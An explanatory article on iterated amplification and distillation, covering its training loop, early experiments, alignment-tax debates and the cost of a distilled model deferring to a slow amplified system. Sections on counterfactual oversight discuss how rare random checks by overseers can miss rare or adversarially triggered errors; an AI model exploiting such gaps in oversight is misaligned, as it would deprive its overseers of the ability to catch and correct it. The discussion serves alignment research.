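# Deferral rate and the cost competitiveness of iterated amplification and distillation

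## What are amplification and distillation, and why does the scheme need a fast model?

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), or iterated amplification, is a proposed method for training an AI system on tasks that people can neither do themselves nor reliably judge. Paul Christiano developed it at OpenAI to build systems that are very capable and still faithful to what their users want. The method alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of the current AI model. In distillation, developers train a new model to give the same answer immediately and without help. The new model then replaces the old one as the person's helper, and the cycle repeats.

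Ordinary training needs a way to score the model's work, such as a program that scores a game of Go or a person who labels photographs. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, argue that some tasks, such as making economic policy or designing a transit system, have no such score. No single person can take in the whole problem, and the real outcome arrives years too late to learn from. Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an exposition of Christiano's proposal, describes two more obvious approaches. Developers can reward a system for results, which lets it find strategies no person would think of, but it will then optimise whatever imperfect proxy they wrote down. Or they can train it to copy human experts, which is much safer but keeps it close to human ability. IDA is an attempt to start by imitating experts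 and still go well beyond what one expert can do.

### The training loop

Suppose the question is which of two designs for a public transit system is better. The overseer, the person or process whose judgement the trained model should follow, first writes a subquestion, such as which design would cost more in total, and a copy of the current model answers it. She reads the answer, writes another subquestion, such as what could go wrong with each design, and continues for a fixed number of rounds. Then she weighs the subanswers and writes a final answer, using her values to decide how much a risk of delays should count against a lower cost. The overseer and the copies she consults together make up the amplified system.

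In the next step, distillation, developers collect many questions with the amplified system's final answers and train the model until its own answers match them. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, this training data leaves out the subquestions, so the model has to learn to answer without them. The result is the distilled policy, a fast model that takes one call to give the answer the amplified system would take many calls to give.

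At first the model answers at random, so it gives the overseer no useful help. She can still answer some easy questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. With the model's help on easy questions, she can answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns too. The amplified system is always somewhat better than the model alone, so the model always has something left to imitate. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of the overseer. To save the overseer's time, they also train a second model to imitate how she chooses subquestions and combines subanswers, and use it to produce the training data.

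Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo Zero's neural network can quickly suggest a move on its own. A tree search calls the network many times to find a better move, and the network is then trained to predict the move the search chose. Go's rules determine who won, but in IDA the only standard for a good answer is the one implicit in how the overseer splits questions and combines the results.

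### What one call saves

An amplified system takes much more time and computing power than a single copy of the model. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, illustrate the difference with a toy example, multiplying large numbers. They imagine a neural network that can already add. Its developers teach it single-digit products and multiplication by ten, and show it how to split a larger product into smaller ones.

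To compute 384 × 19, the network first splits it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19. These split again into 300 × 10, 300 × 9, 80 × 19 and 4 × 19. If the network follows the same rules all the way down, it ends up with six partial products:

3000 + 2700 + 800 + 720 + 40 + 36 = 7296

Reaching 7296 this way takes nine elementary multiplications, plus further calls to choose the splits and add up the results. For example, 300 × 9 takes three of the nine, first 3 × 9 and then two multiplications by ten. A distilled policy that has learnt the task gives the answer in one call.

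The number of partial products in a multiplication grows only with the product of the two numbers' lengths, but other problems grow much faster when decomposed. Suppose the question is to sum a function over every string of zeros and ones that fits the pattern 0??1??, where each question mark stands for either digit. The natural split fills the first question mark with 0 in one subquestion and with 1 in the other. Each additional question mark doubles the number of values to look up, so four require 16 lookups and thirty would require more than a billion. Evans and colleagues describe this general difficulty when they warn that full decomposition can take a number of calls exponential in the size of the problem.

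IDA avoids running the full tree even during training. When training reaches 384 × 19, the model should already be able to compute 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 in one call each. The amplified system then only has to split the problem, call the model twice and add the results. Distillation trains the model to produce the answer in a single call, after which 384 × 19 can be part of a larger problem.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a single call may not have room for so much computation. A small, simple network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call, even from correct answers, and no model can in general compress an exponential tree of calls into one. They are somewhat reassured by AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, whose network plays imperfectly but is still very strong by human standards.

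More recent work on multiplication suggests that how a network is trained matters a good deal. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. When they trained it on problems and answers alone, it got fewer than 1% right, and a network with six times as many layers did no better. When they included the written working in the training data and gradually removed it, the small network reached 100% without any written working by the end. For IDA, this suggests that a network that fails to absorb a slow procedure may still have the capacity for it, but the form of distillation described above uses only questions and answers, the training method that failed here.

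A model that trains on its own answers also trains on any mistakes in them. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) had small transformers answer slightly harder problems in each round, then train on those answers. A model that started with sums of up to 16 digits reached 100 digits with almost no errors. In multiplication, where the model wrote out its steps, errors accumulated until the process failed. It recovered once the researchers filtered out answers that were suspiciously short or disagreed with a majority vote.

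### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tried the whole loop on five small algorithmic problems. The model had to apply a permutation many times, evaluate a chain of variable assignments, add up values that fit a wildcard pattern like the one above, find the distance between two points in a directed graph, and find the label attached to a connected group of points. A hand-written program replaced the human overseer and broke each question into simpler ones. For instance, to find where an element lands after 20 applications of a permutation, the program would first get the element it reaches after 10, then find where that element lands after 10 more.

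For comparison, the researchers trained a model on the correct answers in the ordinary way. Amplification solved all five problems without those answers and needed at most modestly more training steps. It used about twice as much computation per question, because the amplified system had to generate each answer before the model could learn from it. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question.

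These results showed that the loop can be stable and reasonably efficient when good splits exist and are easy to specify. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), describes the setting as "simple toy algorithmic domains", and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can usefully split real-world tasks. In the training curves, the model's accuracy always stayed below that of the amplified system it was imitating, which matters for the question of cost.

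### Attempts with language models

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have run the full loop on language models with people splitting the tasks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study of how people and AI can check facts together, lists iterated amplification among techniques that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Several projects have run parts of the loop, or versions without people.

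The closest experiment to this scheme is probably in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026), by Feng, Panaganti and colleagues. They had several language models work together on questions, for example by debating or by merging their weights, and then trained each model separately on the joint answers. The improved models then worked together again, for up to three rounds. Across 15 tasks, the individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the collaborating group by 14.9%. So distillation does seem able to give a single language model most of the benefit of a group, at the running cost of one model. But no overseer guides the group, and the models do not have to break a question into parts, so the experiment leaves open whether distillation would preserve the benefits of a careful human process.

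The start-up Deep Cogito uses the name IDA for its own training method. In its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), amplification means giving a model more computation through written reasoning, answer checking and repeated sampling, and distillation means training the model to reach the improved result more directly. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) reports that the company's largest model, with 671 billion parameters, matches a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 while using 60% shorter chains of reasoning. The shorter chains reduce the computation needed to use the model, but this method again involves no human decomposition.

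Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used people only for something like the amplification step, with the roles partly reversed. A language model split each task into subtasks and answered those it was confident about, and human raters checked its answers and supplied the rest. The tasks included spotting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three raters were right on 64.5% of items with this help and 62.5% without it. But on items the model got wrong alone, the raters' accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without it. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference. The result is still discouraging for IDA, because the model can learn from an amplified system only where that system's answers are better than its own.

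### Two kinds of competitiveness

Even if the loop works, developers have to be able to afford it. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it to build a system without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system does what people want from advanced AI, such as filling the same economic roles as rival systems.

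For the imitative form of IDA, Hubinger thinks training competitiveness depends largely on how efficiently a model can learn from imitation. He expects this to go well for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, and less well for fine motor control. He thinks performance competitiveness depends on whether people can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones. If some problems require a flash of insight that a team cannot reproduce by dividing the work, the system will fall short on them. He discusses ability here, but not the price of each answer. Price is also part of performance competitiveness, because a system that gives excellent answers at many times a rival's cost will not fill many economic roles.

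This is why the scheme needs a fast model. Cotra reports that Christiano aims for IDA systems to match conventionally trained ones in running time and resources. She considers this reasonable because the end product is just another learned model, trained in an unusual way, but she treats the resources needed for training as a more open question. The expectation about running time and resources assumes that the distilled policy works alone. Distillation is unlikely to be perfect, and Evans and colleagues suggest that the fast model might fall back on the amplified system for some inputs. Each time it does, the user has to run the slow process that distillation was supposed to replace. The main argument about the cost of IDA is therefore that the scheme stays practical to run only if the distilled policy answers nearly everything itself.

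The deferral rate and the cost ratio determine how strict that "nearly" has to be. The deferral rate is the share of inputs that the distilled policy hands to the slower system instead of answering alone. The cost ratio is the cost of consulting the slower system once, divided by the cost of one fast answer. If the cost ratio is low, the distilled policy can defer a fair number of inputs at moderate cost. If the ratio is in the thousands, deferring even one input in a hundred will cost more than all the fast answers together. The 2018 experiments provide no deferral rate because the trained model had no way to hand a question back.

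## How much extra cost can a safe system carry and still be used?

How much deferral is practical in IDA depends on how much extra cost people will accept for a safe system before they choose a less safe one. Writers on AI safety call this extra cost an alignment tax. The *alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The cost can be extra computing, extra labour, lost time or worse performance. According to the blog post *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and Christiano popularized the term.

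Christiano distinguishes two ways to deal with the alignment tax, the extra cost of making a system aligned. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making the methods that developers already want to use easier to align. IDA is mainly an attempt to reduce the tax, but if its fast model defers, some of the tax remains to be paid.

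The strictest standard is that a safe system should carry no extra cost. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training agents on a learned model of what their users want. They listed "economical" among the desired properties, meaning that training aligned agents should have no drawbacks in cost or performance compared with other training methods, so that nobody has a reason to build unaligned ones. Christiano had already argued with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, about whether a small extra cost would be tolerable.

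### The argument over 1%

The argument took place in the comments on Dai's 2013 post *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*. The post is about how an advanced AI could deal with unsolved philosophical problems, such as what is morally valuable. In one approach, the AI relies on the judgement of human philosophers without its builders understanding how that judgement works. Dai placed Christiano's designs in this group and worried that nobody could test them safely. Like IDA, which came later, these designs had an AI learn to act in ways a human overseer would approve of after careful thought.

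Christiano expected such systems to be within a factor of two of the best possible efficiency, and hoped they would come much closer. He said he would count a large loss of efficiency as a failure. Dai then asked whether competition might push people towards riskier behaviour even if everyone would be better off without it. Christiano answered that the riskier policy might be 1% cheaper, and probably less than that.

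Dai thought 1% was much too low. If an AI invented an improvement to itself, a careless overseer might approve it immediately, while a careful one would ask for an explanation she could understand and take time to assess it. Dai thought this could easily add more than 1% to the work of inventing the improvement, and perhaps more than 100%. Christiano replied that the overseer would ask very rarely. If she checked one decision in 10,000, each check could take a hundred times as much work as the decision itself and still add only 1% on average.

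Dai did not think rare checks solved the problem, because the AI would still have to predict what the overseer would conclude if she did check. Christiano thought this prediction was unnecessary, because the AI could take an action it had good reason to think was right and work out how to defend it only if someone asked. This reply depends on keeping the slow evaluation out of ordinary use.

Dai also raised something close to deferral. An AI unsure of its overseer's values might meet ethical questions every day and have to wait for her answer each time. He expected this to be worse for overseers with complex or uncertain ethical views. Christiano thought that even a billion such questions would be manageable, and that far fewer would be needed. He guessed that, with the choices available today, an AI could secure more than 99% of the value he cared about by asking him a dozen or so questions.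 They disagreed about how far a system can generalise from each answer, and neither had measurements. If one answer settles thousands of later cases, the deferral rate falls as the system learns, but if new kinds of question keep appearing, it may not.

They also disagreed about how a 1% efficiency gap would affect competition. Dai pointed out that in many fields the difference between the best and the second best is already the difference between profit and loss. The gap matters more for AI because a developer can copy the best system as often as customers want it, whereas the best accountant in a city can serve only so many clients, which leaves work for the others. Dai therefore expected that in most fields nobody would have a good reason to choose an AI even 1% less efficient than the best.

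Christiano accepted that a 1% advantage in productivity could raise profits by more than 1%. But he argued that this happens only when a firm sells widely, and a firm that sells widely is easier to regulate than one that works in secret. He suggested several ways to close a small gap, while warning that the details were unusually speculative:

- Governments could impose a very small general tax and direct slightly more of the proceeds to safe projects.
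- Regulators could require every project to bear most of the cost of oversight, for example by setting a minimum level of human involvement.
- Governments could pay for the expensive part of oversight, such as the human overseers, and provide it free to any project.

Dai doubted that regulators could tell which projects were neglecting safety, since a project might be advancing quickly for other reasons. He also pointed out that someone could copy a safe system and remove its mandatory oversight. Christiano replied that evasion usually has its own cost, which only has to exceed the 1% that evasion would save.

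Dai seems right that in an unregulated market for interchangeable products, even a 1% cost difference could decide which seller customers choose. Christiano also seems right that a policy could offset 1%, but his answer gets weaker as the gap grows. To offset a 100% overhead, a tax would have to double the price of the unsafe product, and anyone who evaded the tax would save that same amount. So Dai's more serious objection is that careful oversight will cost far more than 1%.

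### From 1% to double

Christiano also argued that a gap of 1% is not worrying because it takes a very long time to matter. Suppose people using unsafe AI control 10% of the world's resources, and their wealth grows 1% faster than everyone else's. He calculated that they would control about 11% by the time the economy had grown a thousandfold. While everyone else's wealth grows by a factor of 1,000, theirs grows by a factor of 1,000 to the power of 1.01, or about 1,072. Their share becomes 107.2 / (900 + 107.2), or 10.6%.

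In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano considers larger gaps, measuring a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task. He thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap between safe and unsafe systems but is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. He estimates that in today's economy, a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply a group's relative influence by 30 to 1,000 each decade. He concludes that researchers gain more by raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% than from 1% to 10%. A system that is 90% efficient costs about 11% more than the cheapest one.

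A cost disadvantage matters less in a short race than over decades of compound growth, because luck has more effect on who wins. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano (2015) imagined two projects competing to take over the world, with the more productive one winning. He assumed that each project's productivity varies at random, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. A project with a 5% disadvantage would then have about a 48% chance of winning. He called this drop from even odds regrettable but far from catastrophic, though he noted that the disadvantage would matter more with many competitors or if the luck averaged out over time.

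In a later essay Christiano went further, suspecting that aligned AI could acceptably be 10% more expensive, or maybe even twice as expensive, because society has some ability to coordinate and other safeguards exist. He still wanted researchers to aim for no overhead, since a demanding goal makes them notice problems they would otherwise ignore. He suspected that many designs with apparently minor inefficiencies would prove completely impractical.

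Christiano made a similar point in 2015, when he warned that people can easily argue that an approach is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective, which means a millionfold cost rather than a tenfold one. The warning applies to deferral because a developer who assumes the model will hand back "only a few" inputs could be wrong about the total cost by a very large factor.

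### Cost per answer and delay to release

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the burden of aligning a model into three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the winter of 2022–23. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the money and effort spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a newly trained model aligned enough to release.

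Leike expresses the performance tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If a developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If the developer needs four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. That figure is correct if the system first gives one ordinary answer and then generates four more, as it might when it defers. If the four answers replace the ordinary one, only three are extra, and the tax is 30%.

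Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Customers who use models through an API can switch suppliers very easily, and over time many would leave one that charged 10% more. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He acknowledges that the products also differed in other ways, so the example is weak evidence about the effect of the restrictions. It also concerns lost usefulness more than price.

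He also gives an example where the tax was negative. InstructGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Alignment training had made the small model much more useful, so customers had a selfish reason to want the training.

Both examples suggest that buyers' willingness to pay the extra cost depends on who benefits from it. If the amplified system gives noticeably better answers on the inputs it receives, customers may pay for it. If it mainly prevents harm to other people, or harm that customers cannot see, they have much less reason to pay. The market would then be closer to the one Dai described, and a safe system would need the kind of public support that Christiano proposed.

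Deferral adds to the cost of running a system for as long as people use it, while delay and development costs arise once for each model, or less often if the company can reuse the work. Leike reports that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and that OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three by reusing data and code. He estimates that the development cost was roughly 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, and most of it did not depend on the size of the model. A company can spread development costs over all the answers the model gives. More customers would not reduce the overhead from deferral, because they would also bring more deferred inputs.

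A developer with a lead over its rivals can therefore absorb a delay, but the lead does not make each answer cheaper. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the date a system is ready would matter most if a single project could improve its AI quickly enough to gain a decisive advantage. In that case, a project whose system was twice as capable and half the price would lose if it took 100 days longer to build. If AI instead took over the economy gradually, over several decades, cost and performance would matter much more than the date. Kokotajlo considers IDA reasonably competitive on date but less so on cost and performance, though he describes these ratings as quick impressions. On this view, deferral would hurt IDA most in a gradual transition, because its higher running costs would have decades to take effect.

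Some uses involve no market. Leike argues that a system doing alignment research for its own developer could carry a tax of 10 or even 100 times the normal cost, depending on how much work it had to do. For example, if the research would normally cost 1% of the budget for developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%. Delay would still matter, because the research has to keep up with progress in AI.

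### Three budgets

These positions suggest testing IDA against overheads of 1%, 10% and 100%. Christiano's early estimate was 1%, which Dai thought both unrealistic and large enough to lose buyers. Christiano thinks society could probably handle 10%, while Leike thinks that much might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The highest overhead that Christiano suggested might be acceptable is 100%.

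The table applies Christiano's two simple models to each budget. In the growth model, users of unsafe AI start with 10% of all resources, and their wealth grows faster by a percentage equal to the overhead. In the race model, the safe project competes once against a single rival whose costs are lower by the overhead.

| Overhead of the safe system | Unsafe users' share after the careful part of the economy grows 1,000-fold | Safe project's chance of winning a single race |
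|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10.6% | 49.6% |
| 10% | 18.1% | 46% |
| 100% | 99.1% | 24% |

At a 10% overhead, the unsafe share nearly doubles, but only over a period of growth that Christiano compared to all of history since the year 0. At 100%, unsafe users end up with almost everything unless governments or other groups intervene. Both models assume that an overhead reduces growth or productivity only in proportion to its size. Dai expects buyers to abandon a slightly more expensive system altogether when AI can be copied. If they do, even the 1% budget could be too high for a product sold on price alone.

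## Can the slow consultations be confined to training?

A safe system could meet even a 1% budget if the deployed model rarely consulted the slow system. This is Christiano's main reply to the worry about cost. Developers use the slow system to produce training data, and the trained model then acts alone, at the same cost per answer as any other model of its size. Christiano developed the idea for systems that learn to act as a human overseer would approve, but it applies equally to a distilled policy.

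### The human in the counterfactual loop

An autonomous system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery can run without supervision, wait for a person's instructions, or act while a person watches and can override it. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* proposes another arrangement. Whenever the system needs a human judgement, it predicts what a person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. It also flips a biased coin that very rarely lands heads, for example once in 100,000 decisions. If it lands heads, a person receives the relevant context and gives feedback, possibly long after the system has acted.

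Nobody has to wait for the overseer under this arrangement. She can spend hours on a decision that the system made in seconds, and one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day. In IDA the prediction also needs no extra call, because the distilled policy's answer already predicts the amplified system's answer. Running a separate predictor as large as the system for every decision could by itself double the computation required.

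Christiano argues that the odds of a check cannot be zero, because an overseer who steps in once a century may forget what she is supposed to do, and because the system needs some real feedback to learn from. He expects a capable system to need very little feedback, because it can use related information. For example, someone who hears a person say "be careful with those boxes" can predict that the person would object to any plan that involves dropping them. A weak system may need to consult the overseer regularly, though many similar systems could share the results.

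The average cost of checking is the probability of a check multiplied by its cost, which is how Christiano reached his figure of 1% in the exchange with Dai. He recalled there that he had originally suggested checking 1% of cases, not one in 10,000. If 1% of cases were checked, a check costing 100 times as much as the decision would double the total cost. The argument therefore depends on how low the probability of a check can safely be. At 0.001%, a check could cost 1,000 times as much as an ordinary decision and add only 1% to the total.

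A model that defers picks out the inputs it is unsure about and gets better answers to them before anyone acts. Random checks, by contrast, fall mostly on easy inputs, and feedback from a check on a hard input may come too late to change what the system did.

Slow consultations during deployment show developers how the model behaves in real use. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares counterfactual oversight to ordinary supervised learning in which developers keep training on a random subset of live cases, which they choose and label after the model has acted. If the model cannot predict which cases they will choose, the checked and unchecked cases cannot differ noticeably, so a model that behaves well on the checked cases should behave well on the rest. He thinks most systems do not need this much care, and is mainly interested in showing that a robust solution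 exists and is relatively cheap.

### Learning from rare feedback

In the essay where he suggested that a 10% or even 100% overhead might be acceptable, Christiano says he is aiming for a modest "additive overhead". He means an extra cost that stays the same however hard the problem is and however capable the AI becomes.

Christiano compares a system that maximises the overseer's score, A, with an ideal one that maximises V, the true value of an action to its users. If the expected value of A equals the expected value of V for every action, given any evidence the system might have, the two systems will choose the same actions. The overseer's score has to reflect whatever the system can work out about V, but she can be wrong about other things. Christiano finds this plausible because she could spend several hours evaluating a decision that took a minute, making hundreds of calls to assistants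 as capable as the system she is judging.

He then claims that any reasonably effective approach to alignment could supply the training data. If developers can build an aligned system that is 10% as efficient as an unaligned one, they can use it as the overseer to train an efficient aligned system, and pay the tenfold cost only for the training data. The claim depends on training being able to transfer the slow system's good behaviour to the fast one, and IDA relies on the same assumption about distillation.

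Christiano also describes a way to train on the overseer's score while rarely asking for it. Developers first train a second model to predict her score, and call the prediction A′. In every trial the system receives A′ as its reward. In a random fraction ε of trials, the developers also consult the overseer and add a correction of (A − A′)/ε. The average reward is then exactly the overseer's score:

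A′ + ε × (A − A′)/ε = A

The drawback is noise. The correction equals (A − A′)/ε with probability ε and is otherwise zero, so its second moment, the average of its square, is

ε × [(A − A′)/ε]² = (A − A′)²/ε

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the prediction is typically off by 0.1. If the developers consult the overseer in 10% of trials, the second moment is 0.1. If they consult her in 0.001% of trials, the second moment is 1,000 and a typical correction is 10,000 times the maximum score. A few corrections of that size could easily destabilise training.

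Christiano suggests setting ε roughly equal to the predictor's root-mean-square error, which keeps the second moment about as small as the error. By this rule, developers could set ε to 0.001% only if the predictor were typically within 0.00001 of the overseer's score.

A long training run can tolerate more noise, because the corrections average out. With a typical error of 0.1, measuring the average reward to within 0.01 takes about 100 checks, whatever the value of ε. A smaller ε makes the training run longer, because those checks take about 1,000 trials when ε is 10% and 10 million when it is 0.001%. A model has to learn much more than one average, so the real numbers would be larger.

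Experiments with learned reward models suggest that training can succeed with sparse human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and Brown trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on about 0.1% of their interactions. They could teach some new behaviours with about an hour of a person's time. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match the performance of a language model trained on 200,000. Their method updates the model as labels arrive and selects the comparisons likely to be most informative. Neither method uses Christiano's correction, so the trained system inherits any lasting error in the reward model.

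### Spreading the cost over use

Suppose developers train a distilled policy on a million answers from the amplified system, and each costs 1,000 times as much as a fast answer. The labels cost as much as a billion fast answers. If the finished model gives 100 billion answers over its lifetime, they add 1% to its running cost:

(1,000,000 × 1,000) / 100,000,000,000 = 1%

A million labels collected before release add 10% to the cost of 10 billion answers and 100% to the cost of one billion. Checking each answer with a probability of 0.001% would also produce about a million checks over 100 billion answers, at the same total cost. But the total cost of those checks grows with use, whereas the cost of the labels is spread over more answers as use grows.

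This calculation favours companies with many users and long-lived models. If a developer replaces its model after every billion answers and has to buy a million new labels each time, the overhead stays at 100%, however many answers the developer sells in total.

Developers may well need new labels as training proceeds. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano points out that one set of labelled photographs can train many image classifiers, but a person's rating of a model's own answer is specific to that model. Training changes the model's answers, and the new answers need new ratings. He considers the expense of these ratings a particularly hard constraint for work on controlling AI, and possibly a long-term obstacle. IDA has a similar problem, since each round produces a new amplified system whose better answers the next model has to learn.

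Nobody knows how many labels would be enough. *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* gives reasons to expect the number to fall. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and an instruction to follow people's intentions contains little information for a model that already understands it. But reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can take tens of millions of samples even for simple video games. Developers may also prefer to supervise specialised tasks directly instead of trusting a model to generalise.

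In the discussion below the post, its author estimates that training on human feedback took thousands of hours of people's time at the time. The author thinks developers would probably pay more than 1% of total training costs for alignment, which would buy well over 100 times as much feedback. That estimate covers only human time, but an amplified system would also need computation for every label.

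Cotra left IDA's training cost an open question. In a later discussion, another researcher guessed that Christiano would call the training plausibly competitive with reinforcement learning on a fixed reward. The extra human effort could be a small fraction of the total if systems could learn well from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled trials. The researcher found it very hard to predict how IDA would compare with language models trained like GPT-2. That comparison matters more now because developers first train their leading models on large amounts of text.

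### What distillation costs in practice

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the cost of distillation, though they used ordinary models as teachers. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* argues that copying abilities a model gained through reinforcement learning is much cheaper than the reinforcement learning itself. Its author also expects distillation to be cheaper than pretraining, the initial training on text, but is less certain of this and does not know whether a developer could reproduce a base model as good as GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the original computation.

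*RLiD* (2026) shows how large the saving can be. The researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to do household tasks in a text-based game. With reinforcement learning alone, it needed 11–14 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to reach a success rate of 80–86%. When it first copied decisions from a stronger model's successful games, it succeeded on at least 99.3% of unseen games, and the reinforcement learning that followed took only 2.1–2.6 GPU-hours. These GPU-hours cover only the smaller model's reinforcement learning, and the paper lists the compute used to train the stronger model separately.

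The saving shrinks or disappears in on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own answers during training and the teacher scores them. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), this took about 16 hours on one processor, compared with about 14 for reinforcement learning. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) found that a slightly larger teacher adds a little computation, but that the student learnt to write shorter answers, which saved more computation than the teacher added.

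The compute needed for training depends heavily on how often the teacher has to run. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) compared methods over 100 training steps for a student with 1.7 billion parameters. A method in which teacher and student took turns writing throughout training used 173.3 GPU-hours, and standard on-policy distillation used 56.8. Shortening the student's answers reduced this to 11.7. The method that needed the least compute used 5.0, because the researchers generated all the student's answers and had the teacher score them once, before training began. This is encouraging for IDA, because an amplified system is far too slow to run at every step. But answers collected in advance come from an earlier version of the student, so they may miss mistakes that it starts making later.

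Published totals often leave out part of the teacher's cost. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports 16–37 GPU-hours for training its students, excluding teacher preparation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) explains when it is reasonable to leave such costs out. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, its training is not an extra expense, and if many students learn from its stored outputs, the cost can be spread across them. In the worst case, the full cost of training and running the teacher goes toward a single student. IDA may be close to this case, because developers train the intermediate models mainly to help produce the final one.

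Even a complete distillation run can be small by industry standards. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a total of 102 GPU-hours for one model and 1,827 for another trained on faster processors. The teachers generated all the training text. In *MENTOR* (2025), which trained small models to use tools, generating the teacher's examples added roughly one hour. According to the paper, the eventual saving depends on how many queries the small model answers and how much cheaper it is to run than the teacher.

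All these teachers are models working alone, without a person. If each example in *MENTOR* had taken 1,000 times as long to generate, that one hour would have become about six weeks on the same hardware. The measurements support the claim that a model can learn from existing answers with little compute, but the compute an amplified system would need to produce those answers remains unmeasured.

### Errors that nobody checks

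Confining the slow system to training works only if the distilled policy is reliable on inputs that nobody checks. Christiano accepts that a system with a human in the counterfactual loop can fail by predicting her judgement wrongly, and that a weak predictor may make errors she would have caught. In reply to Dai, he added that overseers can ask rarely only if the AI can find a policy they will predictably approve of. *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's summary of his grant for this research, lists two problems to solve: harm from incorrect predictions, and how a person can oversee decisions too complex for her to understand unaided.

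Random checks measure common errors well but seldom find rare ones. Suppose the model makes a serious mistake once in a million answers, and the overseer checks 0.001% of its answers. Over 100 billion answers it will make about 100,000 serious mistakes, and her million checks will find one on average. Christiano says the need to handle adversarial errors sets the lower limit on how often she must check, rather than the amount of information a system needs in order to learn. An attacker who knows which inputs cause a mistake can keep sending them, so even a very rare failure could become common before she sees an example.

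Such checks may be enough if each mistake does little harm and the developers can correct the model later. If a single mistake could be catastrophic, correcting the model afterwards is little use. The developers would then want the model to detect inputs it may get wrong and get the slow system's answer before acting, so the slow system would again add to the running cost.

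## Why would a distilled model still hand some inputs back?

A distilled model needs the slow system on inputs where its own answer is likely to be significantly worse. Distillation would eliminate such inputs only if it were perfect, which Hubinger notes would require infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinitely long training. One call to the distilled model uses a fixed amount of computation, so it cannot in general reproduce an exponentially growing tree of calls, as in the multiplication and wildcard problems above. Training also covers only some of the inputs the model will receive, and Evans and colleagues expect larger errors on the rest.

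### What search adds in Go and chess

Researchers can measure how much a single call loses in game-playing programs by running the same network with and without search. In the discussion below his 2018 post *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano pointed out that AlphaZero's network imitates the program's search quickly but with some loss.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured this loss for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. With search and five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, which played the move to which it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055. On this scale, a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75% of games, so a gap of 2,130 points leaves the weaker player almost no chance of winning. The network alone was still good at Go, with a rating close to that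 of the first published AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion.

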